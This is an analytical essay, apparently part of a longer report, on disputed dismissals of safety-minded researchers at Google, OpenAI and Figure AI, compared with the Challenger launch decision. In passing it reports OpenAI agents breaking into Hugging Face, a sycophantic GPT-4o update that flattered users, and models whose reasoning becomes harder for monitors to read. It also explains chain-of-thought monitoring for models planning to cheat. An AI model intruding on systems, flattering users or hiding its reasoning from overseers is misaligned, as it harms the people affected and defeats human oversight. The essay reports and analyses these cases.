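A colleague's experience suggests that the person who used the word "fraud" wasn't the only one penalized. Amir Yazdanbakhsh, a researcher who had worked on the comparisons, wrote in June 2021 that he feared retaliation because his manager was an author of the *Nature* paper. Chatterjee alleges that Google denied Yazdanbakhsh a promotion the next year, and that the manager said it was because of the time Yazdanbakhsh had spent on the critical paper. A manager can fairly mark someone down for ignoring assigned work, but if managers never assign anyone to check the company's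 claims, that rule will always count against the people who check them.

### Was he right about the chips?

Outside tests have mostly supported Chatterjee's technical point. In March 2023, researchers at the University of California, San Diego reported that Google's method didn't perform as claimed, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Google's researchers objected that the San Diego team had skipped training the program on earlier chips, had used far less computing power, and had stopped training too soon. The San Diego team repeated the work with changes meant to address these objections. On three public designs, its version of Google's method needed 9%, 15% and 44% more wire than a commercial tool, although it did better than simulated annealing on one of the three.

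Google says it has used the method to design several generations of its own chips. That shows the method is useful, but not that it is better than the alternatives. In 2024, Communications of the ACM reported that many experts were still waiting for proof that it even matched commercial tools. Some of the critics have interests of their own. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* points out that one of them, Igor Markov, worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

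*Nature*'s editors investigated the paper, left it in place and published an addendum describing more of its methods. Chatterjee may therefore have been right that the comparisons were unfair, but mistaken in believing that his colleagues intended to deceive anyone.

He had a legal reason to allege fraud. The California statute he sued under protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, and exaggerated results are not a breach in themselves. Google punished him for the same accusation that gave him this protection. He says that after the warning he avoided the word "fraud" at a meeting about his paper, although he still meant it.

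In July 2023 a California judge tentatively denied Google's request to dismiss Chatterjee's lawsuit. The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023) reports that the judge found he had adequately supported his claim of retaliation for refusing to take part in an illegal act. At that stage a court decides only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a case. No verdict or settlement appears to be public. A verdict wouldn't settle whether Google should have published his paper, because he expressly didn't claim that Google's refusal to publish it was a penalty.

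### What the comparison adds

| | Gebru | Chatterjee |
|---|---|---|
| What the paper criticised | Large language models | A Google chip-design method |
| Google's objection to it | It ignored relevant research | It fell below publication standards |
| Chance to answer | She could hear criticisms read aloud, and says nobody engaged with her reply | He argued with a committee for months |
| Time from open dispute to departure | About two weeks | About 16 months |
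| Google's account of the departure | A resignation | A dismissal with cause |

Chatterjee's case makes it more likely that an unwelcome conclusion was enough to get a paper blocked at Google. Nobody has suggested that he was penalised for criticising the company's diversity record, and he says that one of his evaluations praised his contribution to diversity work. His experience is a reason to doubt that a White man would have been free to publish Gebru's paper.

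It is harder to explain why Google treated Gebru and Chatterjee differently. Megan Kacholia, a vice-president in the research division, took part in both disputes in November 2020. She and Dean decided against Gebru's paper, and Kacholia gave Gebru an order. Yet Chatterjee says that Kacholia endorsed Collins's defence of him, so she apparently thought he deserved a hearing. But Gebru wanted to publish a criticism of Google's technology, while Chatterjee was then only warning managers privately about a risk to a large contract. When he later tried to publish, Google refused him too. He also never threatened to leave, and by 2022 Google had promised to handle departures more carefully.

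Chatterjee also alleges that the *Nature* paper, which Dean co-authored, went to the journal in November 2020 without the usual internal review. That same month, Dean's division told Gebru to retract a paper that Dean criticised for reaching reviewers late. If the allegation is true, it is good evidence of a double standard for favourable and unfavourable findings. It rests on Chatterjee's word, though, and Google could settle the matter by releasing its review records.

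### Publication limits at OpenAI

Some of OpenAI's disputes with safety staff involved dismissals, but the two best-known complaints about publication did not. Miles Brundage led a team that advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AI that matches human abilities. He left in October 2024, after more than six years in what he called, in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, essentially his dream job. Business Insider quotes him as saying the limits on what he could publish had "become too much".

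He was a fairly mild critic. Obsolete's *End of an Era* quotes his view that some limits on publication are reasonable in industry, and he had helped to write OpenAI's own. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that OpenAI praised his plan to do independent research and offered him money, computing and early access to models. He worried that accepting might compromise his independence, but the praise and the offer are hard to reconcile with hostility towards him.

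OpenAI disbanded Brundage's team when he left and moved its economists under a new chief economist. Meyer suggests that losing the economists, after earlier reductions in his role, may have finally led Brundage to leave. Managers at growing companies often place new executives above early employees, so this needn't have been a response to his research. The effect on his colleagues may have been the same either way. One of them resigned soon afterwards, saying she couldn't see a place at OpenAI to continue this kind of work.

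Staying at OpenAI would also have made Brundage's warnings less persuasive because, he said, outsiders often dismiss claims about AI's dangers as hype when they come from the industry. Managers may weaken a company researcher's warning before it is published, and readers may then dismiss what remains as marketing.

Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, left the company in September 2025. He wrote to colleagues that the team was caught between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to a WIRED report summarised in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Four anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms and that this had contributed to at least two departures from the team. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's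 scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

Both accounts could be true, because a team that studies more subjects can publish more papers in total while holding back unfavourable ones. Suppose a team completes ten studies, five of which find harm, and the company publishes all the favourable studies but only two of the others. Harm would then appear in 29% of the published studies instead of 50%, even though every paper is accurate. To detect this, someone would have to compare approval rates for favourable and unfavourable drafts of similar quality, but OpenAI doesn't disclose which drafts it rejects.

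After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on hard subjects, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. That is reasonable to ask of a company whose products may cause the problem. But an economist who finds that young people are losing their first jobs to AI may have no remedy to offer. If reviewers expect one, they will hold her paper to a standard that papers about rising productivity don't have to meet.

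## Disputed dismissals at OpenAI and Figure AI, 2024 to 2026

Between April 2024 and October 2026, OpenAI dismissed five people who had objected to its security, one of its products or the direction of its research, and the robot maker Figure AI dismissed its head of product safety. Each time the company gave a reason other than the objection. As with Margaret Mitchell's dismissal from Google, outsiders don't know how the company treated employees to whom the same reason applied but who had never objected.

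### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the security memo

Aschenbrenner was a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but it wasn't clear what they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had reportedly played a key part in the attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive five months earlier.

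In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo in 2023 warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its main secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and human resources gave him a warning for doing so. By his account, OpenAI eventually dismissed him for sharing a different document, about preparing for advanced AI, with three outside researchers to get their comments. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that colleagues often asked outsiders for comments in this way.

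Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, summarised the interview in *OpenAI 8: The Right to Warn* and warned that it gave only one side. OpenAI later told the New York Times that Aschenbrenner's concerns hadn't led to his dismissal.

After the board removed Altman, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Aschenbrenner and three other safety-minded employees who had left by May 2024 appeared not to have signed. In Aschenbrenner's case, this may also have annoyed management. But two of the other three publicly explained why they had resigned, and people who distrusted Altman had reason to leave whether or not he held the missing signatures against them.

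Izmailov is not a useful comparator for Aschenbrenner, because nobody has published what Izmailov did, and Transformer counts him among the departing employees known for their concerns about safety, so he can't represent staff who never objected. Colleagues who sent drafts to outside researchers would be a better comparison. If Aschenbrenner is right that this was common, OpenAI's email records should contain many examples and show whether anyone else lost a job over one.

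Other OpenAI employees besides Aschenbrenner complained about security. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people who said staff had raised the problem with executives and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Their complaints make his warning more credible. They also suggest a way to check his account of the dismissal, because if most of the others kept their jobs, he probably wasn't dismissed for the complaint alone.

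### Robert Gruendel and Figure's robots

Gruendel, head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, was worried about physical injuries. He sued the company in federal court in California in November 2025, and CNBC reported his allegations. He says he told Figure's chief executive and chief engineer that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also says that one robot malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure weakened a safety plan it had shown to investors. Figure dismissed him in September 2025, a few days after what he describes as his most direct and best-documented complaints.

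According to Gruendel, Figure told him it was dismissing him because its business direction had changed. After he sued, a spokesperson said Figure had dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations falsehoods. A change of explanation is often a sign of pretext, but managers also give softer reasons in dismissal meetings to avoid an argument. If his performance was poor, Figure should have reviews or emails from before his complaints that document this.

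Even those records might not settle the matter, because warning about dangerous robots was Gruendel's job. A manager could sincerely write that he was slow, negative or hard to work with because of those warnings. The records would be more convincing if they listed tests he hadn't run or standards he had misread.

### Ryan Beiermeister and "adult mode"

Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president for product policy, opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would let ChatGPT produce erotica for adults. According to the Wall Street Journal, she doubted that OpenAI could keep the material away from teenagers. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI told the Journal that her departure was unrelated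 to any issue she had raised.

If the allegation is true, it would be a good reason to dismiss anyone, and the man who complained would have a right to protection. Whether or not it is true, OpenAI would have reason to keep the details private, but the date of his complaint would be informative and would reveal few of them. Altman announced the plan for erotica in October 2025, so a complaint from that summer would make it much less likely that her opposition prompted the complaint. If the complaint came later, it would matter whether the man worked on adult mode and whether OpenAI had dismissed other executives on similar evidence.

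### Three researchers who wanted models to show their reasoning

The most detailed public record concerns Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed on 1 October 2026. All three worked on ways to keep AI systems under human control and were interested in the chain of thought, a feature of recent models.

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. People or other programs can check these steps for signs that the model plans to cheat or break a rule. Researchers call a model monitorable if this works. The method stops working if developers build models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Such models might be more capable, so a company that gives them up could fall behind one that doesn't.

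Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on a 2025 paper that urged the industry to preserve this feature. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes their later work at OpenAI. Korbak helped to write the company's safety strategy and investigated why its newest models, the Astra class, had become harder to monitor. Balesni tested models for misbehaviour. Wang helped to lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

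OpenAI doesn't dispute that the three were good at their jobs. In its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it had supported their work and "placed enormous trust in them". In Gruendel's case, by contrast, poor performance is at issue.

They were also outspoken. Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes a recent post in which Balesni put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 10%. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that popularised it.

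### The proposal, the outside assessors and the leak inquiry

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, gives the fullest account of the months before the dismissals. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid models with hidden reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he removed company secrets from it and sent it to Greenblatt after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt. OpenAI could argue that this authorisation didn't cover sending the text.

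In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, conduct a limited inquiry, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the records. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the inquiry. He had argued internally that METR wouldn't get enough access, while Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak and Greenblatt exchanged messages on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

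On 1 September the technology publication The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI announced internally that it was looking for the source. Its security staff questioned several employees, including Wang, Korbak and Balesni, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the chats with him. Some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

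Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three deny giving any to him or anyone else outside the company. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues add that the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. That is a fairly good argument against a deliberate leak but a much weaker one against a careless leak, since someone who trusts a colleague on a joint project can reveal a secret accidentally.

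Disappearing messages are weaker evidence of leaking if many innocent employees use them. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that an employee leaked, and 90% of leakers use disappearing messages. If 60% of innocent employees also use them, finding them raises the chance only to 14%. If 10% of innocent employees do, it rises to 50%. Korbak says the setting is considered basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, which would favour the 14% figure. OpenAI could check how common the setting is on the phones of other employees it questioned.

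Whether or not anyone leaked, OpenAI also had reason to object to the use of Signal, because it wasn't an approved channel and disappearing messages prevent an employer from finding out what its staff told an outsider about its secrets. But deletion also removes the record an innocent employee would need to prove what he said.

### The reasons the three report

The three were dismissed in the same hour but report different explanations. Korbak says OpenAI told him he had breached its trust by dealing with a third party through unsanctioned channels. In a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the reason concerned how he had communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job" and said OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing.

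Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He and Korbak both say OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the use of Signal wasn't the sole reason.

Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruitment work and says she asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. According to the letter, the executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. In September she opened a sensitive one by mistake, and she says she reported it to the executive within minutes and told nobody else what it contained. If the inboxes were combined as she describes, a record of repeated access proves little, because ordinary use of her own email could produce it. The spokeswoman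 later said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, which makes it less clear what Wang is accused of doing.

These reasons don't contradict one another. An investigation into one leak can uncover different breaches by different people, and a company may dismiss them all at once so that nobody has time to delete evidence. OpenAI's public statements are consistent with this but very general. It first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and on 9 October it referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It also said it remained extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

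A "breach of trust" can mean that a researcher sent a secret design to a competitor, or only that his managers no longer felt he was on their side. In Burris's experiments, people rated an employee who challenged current practice as less loyal than one who defended it. OpenAI's managers might therefore have read an ambiguous message from a critic as a betrayal when they would have read the same message from anyone else as a mistake.

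It is also unclear what the secret was. The Journal says the inquiry concerned the internal designs of OpenAI's models. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which may mean its computing systems. The letter mentions a further rumour about a shared board-level memo. The three say that nobody at OpenAI raised this rumour with them and that they believe it is mistaken.

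In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) argue that OpenAI's recent record gives outsiders little reason to take its word. They point out that OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks. These are reasonable grounds for doubting the company's statements in general, but a company that is slow to admit embarrassing incidents can still have employees who mishandle its secrets. Koch, Turner and Scorah, who help AI whistleblowers, have seen no more of the investigation than anyone else outside OpenAI.

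### OpenAI's need to protect its secrets

OpenAI has strong reasons for strict secrecy. A rival that learned how Astra works could save a great deal of time and money on research. And if the new technique makes models both more capable and harder to monitor, a leak would help other companies build such models, which is what the three researchers wanted to prevent.

OpenAI also faces a real threat of spying. On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department said federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. NDTV reports that, according to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI company. The charge is unproven, and nothing suggests a link to the three researchers. But OpenAI had been trying to tighten its security since at least August, when an executive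 reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to the work. A company that is tightening its security will probably start to enforce rules it used to ignore.

That may explain why the three believed they were following the rules. Their letter says that conduct that was normal in September had become grounds for dismissal in October, and that OpenAI was still working out its policies for the Hugging Face inquiry while it was under way. A company that decides its old habits were too loose would ordinarily announce the stricter rule before dismissing anyone for breaking it, unless the conduct was obviously wrong under the old rule too. OpenAI says the policies were clear, and could support this by publishing the relevant ones with any secrets removed.

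The rule can be fairly simple, as Anthropic has shown. When it agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", it told its employees to share information with them, except for a few categories that included model architectures. An Anthropic researcher may therefore discuss a failed test with METR, but not the design of the model that failed it. This protects the same kind of secret that OpenAI was worried about.

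Suspicion without proof can also justify some action. If a company thinks there is a 20% chance that an employee leaked a design worth billions of dollars, it can reasonably stop showing him new designs, and it could do this by moving him to other work instead of firing him. This would have been difficult for Korbak and Balesni, though, because studying whether a new design hides a model's reasoning requires learning about the design.

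Members of Congress have called the three dismissed employees whistleblowers, but the law may not protect them. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research institute LawAI, as saying that California generally protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties. Bullock thought it probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. Even if OpenAI dismissed the three lawfully, it might have done so in retaliation for their objections.

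### What the timing shows

Supporters of the three have emphasised how quickly the dismissals followed events that embarrassed OpenAI. Koch notes that the three were dismissed two days after Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed a White House accord under which companies would work with outside auditors. But so much happened in the preceding weeks that the timing fits several explanations.

| Event | Time before the dismissals | What a link would suggest |
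|---|---|---|
| METR publishes its report on the Hugging Face attack | About five weeks | A penalty for helping outsiders |
| The Information reports on Astra's design | 30 days | A genuine search for a leak |
| Altman publicly supports giving outside assessors employee-like access | 19 days | A change of mind about access, or a wish to control it |
| Wang opens an executive's email | Up to a month | A breach of the rules on information |
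| Balesni asks why assessors are still negotiating for access | The same week | A penalty for objecting |
| OpenAI signs the White House accord | Two days | No obvious reason for a penalty |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Balesni's description of the week he left. He had asked colleagues why assessors needed to bargain over small improvements when Altman had already promised them much more. This objection is the closest to the dismissals, but it can't have started the inquiry, which was already under way.

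When an employee objects often, a recent objection is very weak evidence that objecting led to her dismissal. Suppose one employee raises an objection about once a month and another about once a year, and the company dismisses both for reasons unrelated to their objections. The first has about a 63% chance of having objected in the 30 days before her dismissal, and the second has about an 8% chance.

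Suppose that when a company dismisses someone for an objection, it does so within 30 days in 80% of cases. If an outsider initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the objection caused the dismissal, learning that the dismissal came within 30 days raises that estimate to 35% for the frequent objector and 81% for the rare one. Korbak had been raising concerns for months, and all three were publicly critical of the speed or direction of AI development, so they are much closer to the frequent objector.

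Gruendel's job also required him to warn regularly. The timing of his dismissal looks like stronger evidence because he says it came days after a few complaints that he calls his most direct, but he chose those complaints after he knew when Figure had dismissed him. A court could check his choice by reading all his warnings in order, including those Figure accepted without objection.

Long gaps don't rule out retaliation either. Aschenbrenner lost his job months after his memo, and Chatterjee's dispute with Google lasted about 16 months. A cautious employer would wait, to find a better reason and to avoid the suspicion that a sudden dismissal raises. So the 80% in the example above may be too high, which would make a short gap even weaker evidence of retaliation.

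### The comparison that would settle it

Comparing how OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things would test its explanation better than timing does. The investigators questioned people other than the three, so their records may already include some of these employees.

Suppose the investigators found that 12 employees had discussed internal matters with outsiders on Signal, and OpenAI dismissed three of them, all outspoken critics. If only four of the 12 were outspoken critics, a random choice of three would include only critics 1.8% of the time. If nine were, it would do so 38% of the time. The higher number of critics is quite plausible, because people who worry about AI risk are the most likely to talk to safety organisations. Whether the dismissals suggest that OpenAI targeted critics would therefore depend heavily on how many employees not known as critics broke the rule,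 and what happened to them.

In OpenAI's favour, at most a handful of the 394 employees who signed the petition to slow AI development can have lost their jobs in this inquiry, so the company doesn't seem to dismiss people just for agreeing with Wang in public. However, signing a petition takes a minute, while the three were negotiating with executives and outside groups about what OpenAI should build. A company that wanted to weaken a campaign would be more likely to remove its organisers than hundreds of its supporters.

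Even with full records, investigators could unintentionally treat critics more harshly because they expect critics to leak. Suppose an investigator thinks that a typical employee has a 5% chance of being a leaker and an outspoken critic a 20% chance. If he finds that each sent a message that is five times as likely to come from a leaker as from an innocent person, he will put the chance at 21% for the typical employee and 56% for the critic. He may then fire the critic, who seems probably guilty, and only warn the other employee. His inference is sensible if critics really are four times as likely to leak, but if he only assumes that they are, he is discounting the critic.

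Some of the missing information may still come out. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent Altman 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. An answer would identify other possible victims, but employees who mishandled information and kept their jobs would be the most useful comparison.

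California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over what he called a loss of control of its agents. He also accused the company of a culture that puts growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Because of that accusation, the lawsuit could conceivably require OpenAI to produce records of how managers responded to warnings.

### How colleagues reacted

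Other employees have to decide whether it is safe to do what the three did, whatever OpenAI's motive was. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that employees who did either "could be next, without being told why". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, expected the dismissals to discourage dissent of any kind.

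All of these people had already left, and the three have an obvious interest in showing that their dismissals did harm. Current staff could say more, but thezvi observed in October that nobody still at OpenAI had commented. They may be frightened, or they may have been persuaded by evidence they can't discuss. Many employees of large companies also routinely avoid talking publicly about colleagues' dismissals.

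OpenAI presumably wants its staff to be afraid of leaking secrets, but employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conduct to avoid. If OpenAI had said that someone sent a model's design to an outsider, the others could avoid doing that and otherwise work as before. Without an explanation, a cautious researcher may stop answering METR's messages. This would affect safety staff more than others because their work requires more contact with outsiders.

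Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI may be reticent because it told Aschenbrenner exactly which act he was fired for, and the company looked worse when he made that public. Employers also have legal reasons to say little about individual dismissals, and describing a leaked secret could reveal it. But whatever the reason, the silence leaves the remaining staff to guess why a colleague was dismissed.

The arrangements OpenAI has since made with outside assessors could add to employees' caution. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report, says that staff at one assessor, Apollo Research, must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and isn't on an approved list. An unlisted employee who is worried about her manager's reaction therefore can't discuss a concern with Apollo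 without OpenAI finding out. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

OpenAI could measure the effect of the dismissals using its records of how often employees post concerns in internal channels and how often they contact outside assessors through approved ones. A drop after 1 October among safety staff, with no similar drop among engineers who rarely deal with outsiders, would suggest that the dismissals had frightened people. If only unapproved contacts fell, staff had probably learned the rule OpenAI wanted to teach them.

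### The six dismissals compared

| | Aschenbrenner | Gruendel | Beiermeister | Wang, Korbak and Balesni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection | OpenAI's security was too weak | Figure's robots could seriously injure people, and the company had weakened its safety plan | OpenAI couldn't keep erotica away from teenagers | Companies were losing the ability to monitor models' reasoning, and development was too fast |
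| Standing beforehand | Superalignment researcher with a warning for sending his memo to the board | Head of product safety | Vice president for product policy | Central to several safety projects, with OpenAI's acknowledged trust |
| Time to dismissal | Months after the memo | Days after his most direct complaints, by his account | About three months after OpenAI announced the plan | Months after their first concerns, and days after Balesni's last known one |
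| Company's stated reason | Leaking information | A change in business direction, then poor performance | Sex discrimination against a colleague | Mishandling sensitive information and a breach of trust |
| Person's reply | He had removed sensitive details, and others shared drafts too | The stated reason was a pretext | The allegation is false | They leaked nothing and acted within their jobs |
| Missing evidence that would decide it | The document, and how OpenAI treated others who sent drafts out | Performance reviews from before the complaints | The date and content of the colleague's complaint, and the outcome of similar ones | The investigators' findings, the rules in force, and the treatment of others who broke them |

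## Warnings overruled and warnings heeded in company decisions

Disputes over dismissals show what happened to people who objected, but not always whether the company acted on their warnings. Famous decisions, like famous whistleblowers, are a biased sample, so cases where objectors succeeded are as informative as cases where they failed, though harder to find.

### The Challenger launch

No AI company has published anything like the record of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident then questioned the main participants in the decision.

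The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between segments against hot gas. On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature might be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and after that flight the engineer Roger Boisjoly had found blackened grease between the rings, a sign that gas had got past the first one.

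On a conference call that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a NASA manager, said he was "appalled" but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, argued that the shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing rules and that Thiokol was proposing a new one on the eve of a launch. Somebody pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak in the cold had been much worse, but he couldn't quantify his concern when asked. He and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, had been trying to get the relevant test data since October.

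Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Thompson sketched the joint for them and Boisjoly showed them photographs, but each gave up when he saw he wasn't getting through. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then decided without the engineers. When Thiokol came back on the line, it recommended launching. A NASA manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

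Lund later told the Presidential Commission that he changed his mind because Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening it found itself trying to prove that the booster wouldn't work. Thiokol's warning was correct, but Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved that the booster would fail, because five of the seals held even on the fatal flight.

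Moving the burden of proof can reverse a decision even if everyone agrees on the evidence. If the engineers' data had left a 20% chance of disaster, they could not have proved that the launch would fail, nor could NASA have proved that it would succeed, so whichever side had the burden of proof would have lost. The 24 successful flights Mulloy cited were weak evidence of safety, since a shuttle with a 12% chance of disaster on each flight would still survive 24 in a row about 5% of the time. None of the 24 had launched in such cold.

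Reinartz then chose not to pass the warning to his superiors. Late that night Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, about the rough seas facing the booster recovery ships, but he didn't mention the long argument about the seals. In the morning he told William Lucas, the head of his NASA centre, that Thiokol had raised a concern and later withdrawn it. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the engineers opposed the flight. He had an obvious reason to say this after a fatal launch, but the problem with the seals was missing from the several inches of paperwork for the flight's readiness reviews.

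Mulloy had also waived a launch restriction related to the seals for six flights in a row. His office didn't classify erosion of the rings as an anomaly, so nobody had to log it as one. The evaluators in Dillon and Tinsley's spacecraft experiment reacted to near misses in much the same way.

This was a fairly pure case of discounting, because Thiokol's managers demanded stronger evidence for waiting than they had before. Nothing suggests that it mattered who raised the concern. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer. Mason disagreed, saying that NASA's remarks hadn't made much difference to him. Boisjoly himself thought managers had every right to hear an engineer out and then decide against him.

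### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of why it went ahead with the release.

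Before OpenAI launched the update, automated tests looked good, and a small sample of users who tried it liked it. But some of its expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of their concerns but launched it because users had responded well, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

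The testers' warning was vague. None explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The newsletter Interconnects AI points out that models often seem odd, that it is hard to work out what is wrong with them, and that relying on such impressions feels risky when so many other measurements look fine. The testers' unease may also have had more than one cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update launched with a system message (standing instructions to the model) that had unintended effects.

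Executives could have taken the testers seriously and still made this mistake. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 70% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Their unease raises the chance of a serious fault from 5% to 11%. If trial users like 80% of sound updates but only 20% of faulty ones, a good trial lowers the chance to 3%, and launching looks reasonable. But people enjoy flattery, and if they like a flattering model as often as a sound one, a good trial is no evidence against flattery and the chance stays at 11%.

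OpenAI had another reason to distrust the trial. It had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which its trials also measured, so a model that had learned to please users would do well.

The executives therefore probably erred by trusting the numbers too much rather than by thinking too little of the testers, but the testers' view counted for less either way. Boisjoly was at the same disadvantage when he couldn't quantify his fear. OpenAI's account is credible in that it admits a mistake. But describing the warning as vague also makes the decision look more reasonable, and outsiders can't check that description without the testers' original comments. OpenAI doesn't suggest that any tester suffered for speaking up.

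After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

The most serious dispute about a warning at an AI company concerns the account of a ChatGPT user in Canada who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. OpenAI's systems flagged the account in June 2025, and the company closed it without telling the police. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people, six of them at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself.

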